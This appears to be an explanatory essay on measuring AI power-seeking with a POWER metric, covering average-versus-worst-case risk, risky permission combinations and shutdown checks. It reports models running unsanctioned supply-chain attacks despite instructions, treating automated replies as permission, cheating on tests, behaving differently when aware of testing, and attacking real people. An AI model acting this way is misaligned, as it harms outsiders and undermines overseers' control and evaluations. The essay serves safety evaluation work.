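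GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this kind of activity.

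GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the model occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

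The rate of completed attacks depends on both a model's propensity to attack and its skill. Suppose two models each try in 30% of runs, and one succeeds in 97% of its attempts and the other in 21%. They would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, close to the published figures, even though they were equally willing to try. AISI's other evidence suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra also took unsanctioned actions of any kind at a higher rate than the two older models.

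Policy-relative POWER would not have predicted these rates either, because it averages over many goals, whereas AISI gave the models one task and observed what they did while working on it. A model might be excellent at pursuing goals that involve attacking strangers, but never attack any when it has a different goal.

Propensity also varies with the situation. OpenAI says that in realistic browsing and workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, but it doesn't contradict AISI's result, because a model could be more careful with a customer's files than in a hacking exercise. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings.

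An evaluator also cannot infer how likely a model is to misbehave from how capable it is. In July 2026, AISI reported how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between greater capability and more frequent cheating, and thought that the details of a model's training mattered a lot.

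The main weakness of AISI's attack test is that a model may behave differently once it notices that it is in a simulation. It might attack more freely if it realises nobody can get hurt, or hold back if it suspects a test of its character. The 29.2% rate therefore does not predict how often the model would attack in the real world. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that in AISI's July incident, the model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the evaluation.

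### How an average can hide ruin

Even if an evaluator could overcome all these problems and calculate how much POWER people would keep once an AI system was in use, the result would be an average over the goals the AI might have, as in the grid experiments. A human POWER of 0.6, on a scale where 0 means people can achieve nothing, could correspond to very different situations.

| Design | Human POWER under most AI goals | Share of AI goals that leave people with nothing | Average human POWER |
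|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0% | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 25% | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 1% | 0.792 |

Designs A and B have the same average, but B has a one-in-four chance of ruin if the AI's goal comes from this distribution. Design C has a much higher average than A, so a company that compared only the averages would choose it. But C also has a 1% chance of losing everything, and the average isn't enough to decide whether the improvement in the other 99% of cases is worth that risk, particularly if the loss is permanent and affects people who never agreed to it.

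With independent uniform rewards, the effect would be even harder to see. A person with no options left would have a POWER of 1/2, not 0, for the same reason that a dead end does. Design C would score 0.797, only 0.003 less than a design that never led to ruin.

Sampling can also miss the bad cases altogether. If 1% of AI goals lead to ruin, an evaluator who tests 100 goals has a 37% chance of not drawing any of them. The evaluator would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 if only one goal in a thousand leads to ruin. A few hundred draws are enough to estimate an average to within a few hundredths, but can be far too few to find rare goals that lead to ruin.

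An evaluator can avoid some of this by publishing the whole spread of scores, or at least the lowest score found and the share of AI goals under which human POWER falls below some limit. Another option is a risk-averse total like Heitzig and Potham's, which gives extra weight to futures where people have little power. The worst case over everything the AI could do is also worth reporting, but it would give a bad score to a surgical robot that is very unlikely to hurt anyone as well as to one that probably will.

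### What a score is still good for

These gaps are most damaging when someone uses a single score to declare a system safe. POWER is more useful for comparing two versions of the same small model. The goals, discount rate and level of detail are the same in both, so the evaluator can trace any difference in POWER to the change between them. A route missing from both versions can still distort the comparison.

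For instance, POWER can reveal permissions that are harmless separately but not together. Suppose a software company's assistant can bring about three permanent outcomes, and the company is considering whether to let it edit the code that runs the company's servers, approve changes to that code, or both. If the assistant can only edit, a person still has to approve each edit and rejects any that would lead to a new outcome. If it can only approve changes, it can't write any. With both permissions, it can put its own changes into effect, which raises the number of outcomes to twelve.

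| Permissions | Outcomes the assistant can bring about | POWER for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0.75 |
| Edit only | 3 | 0.75 |
| Approve only | 3 | 0.75 |
| Both | 12 | 0.923 |

A manager who reviewed each request separately could reasonably grant both, since neither adds anything alone. Computing POWER for combinations of permissions would show that the two add power together. The exact scores depend on assuming independent uniform rewards, but the assistant can do at least as well with both permissions as with one, whatever its goals.

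A similar calculation can find when people lose the ability to shut a system down. Suppose the five-state robot's owner can switch it off by remote control after each of its moves, unless it is in the workshop. For each state, the evaluator checks whether the owner can be sure of switching the robot off, whatever moves it makes.

The owner can be sure of switching the robot off when it is in the dock, because the furthest it can go in one move is the hall, where the remote works. She can also be sure when it is in the kitchen. She can't be sure when it is in the workshop, or when it is in the hall, because from there it can enter the workshop before she has another chance to press the button. The hall therefore needs attention, even though the remote works there. This calculation gives the owner's POWER when her only goal is for the robot to be off and the robot acts against her. It doesn't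 depend on the robot's goals, so a bad case isn't lost in an average over them. The same approach can identify states in which logs stop reaching a supervisor.

For larger systems, estimates from records of an agent's behaviour may be good enough to pick out moments for a person to review, as the login experiment suggests. A monitor using these estimates could raise an alarm when an agent's influence suddenly grows, even if nobody had listed the cause in advance. It would also raise false alarms whenever a task legitimately requires more access.

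An evaluator who has found a worrying combination of permissions needs other evidence to judge the risk. Suppose the software company's assistant handles 10,000 tasks a year, and propensity tests suggest that it would attempt an unauthorised change in one task out of 1,000. The company should then expect ten attempts a year. If capability tests suggest that half would succeed, and if reviewers would catch four out of five of those in time, about one a year would get through.

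One such change might be tolerable if the worst it can do is take an internal web page offline for an hour, but not if the same permissions gave access to hospital records. POWER doesn't supply any of these figures. It measures what an agent could achieve, and the outcomes that raise the agent's score may be harmless or disastrous for everyone else.

The other figures also have weaknesses, which POWER can partly offset. AISI based its attack test on earlier incidents, and says that spotting failures that haven't occurred in previous models remains an urgent and open technical question. A model of an agent's permissions can suggest where to look for such failures. For example, an evaluator could notice that two permissions would let an assistant approve its own code, even if nobody has seen that happen, and then build a test for it.
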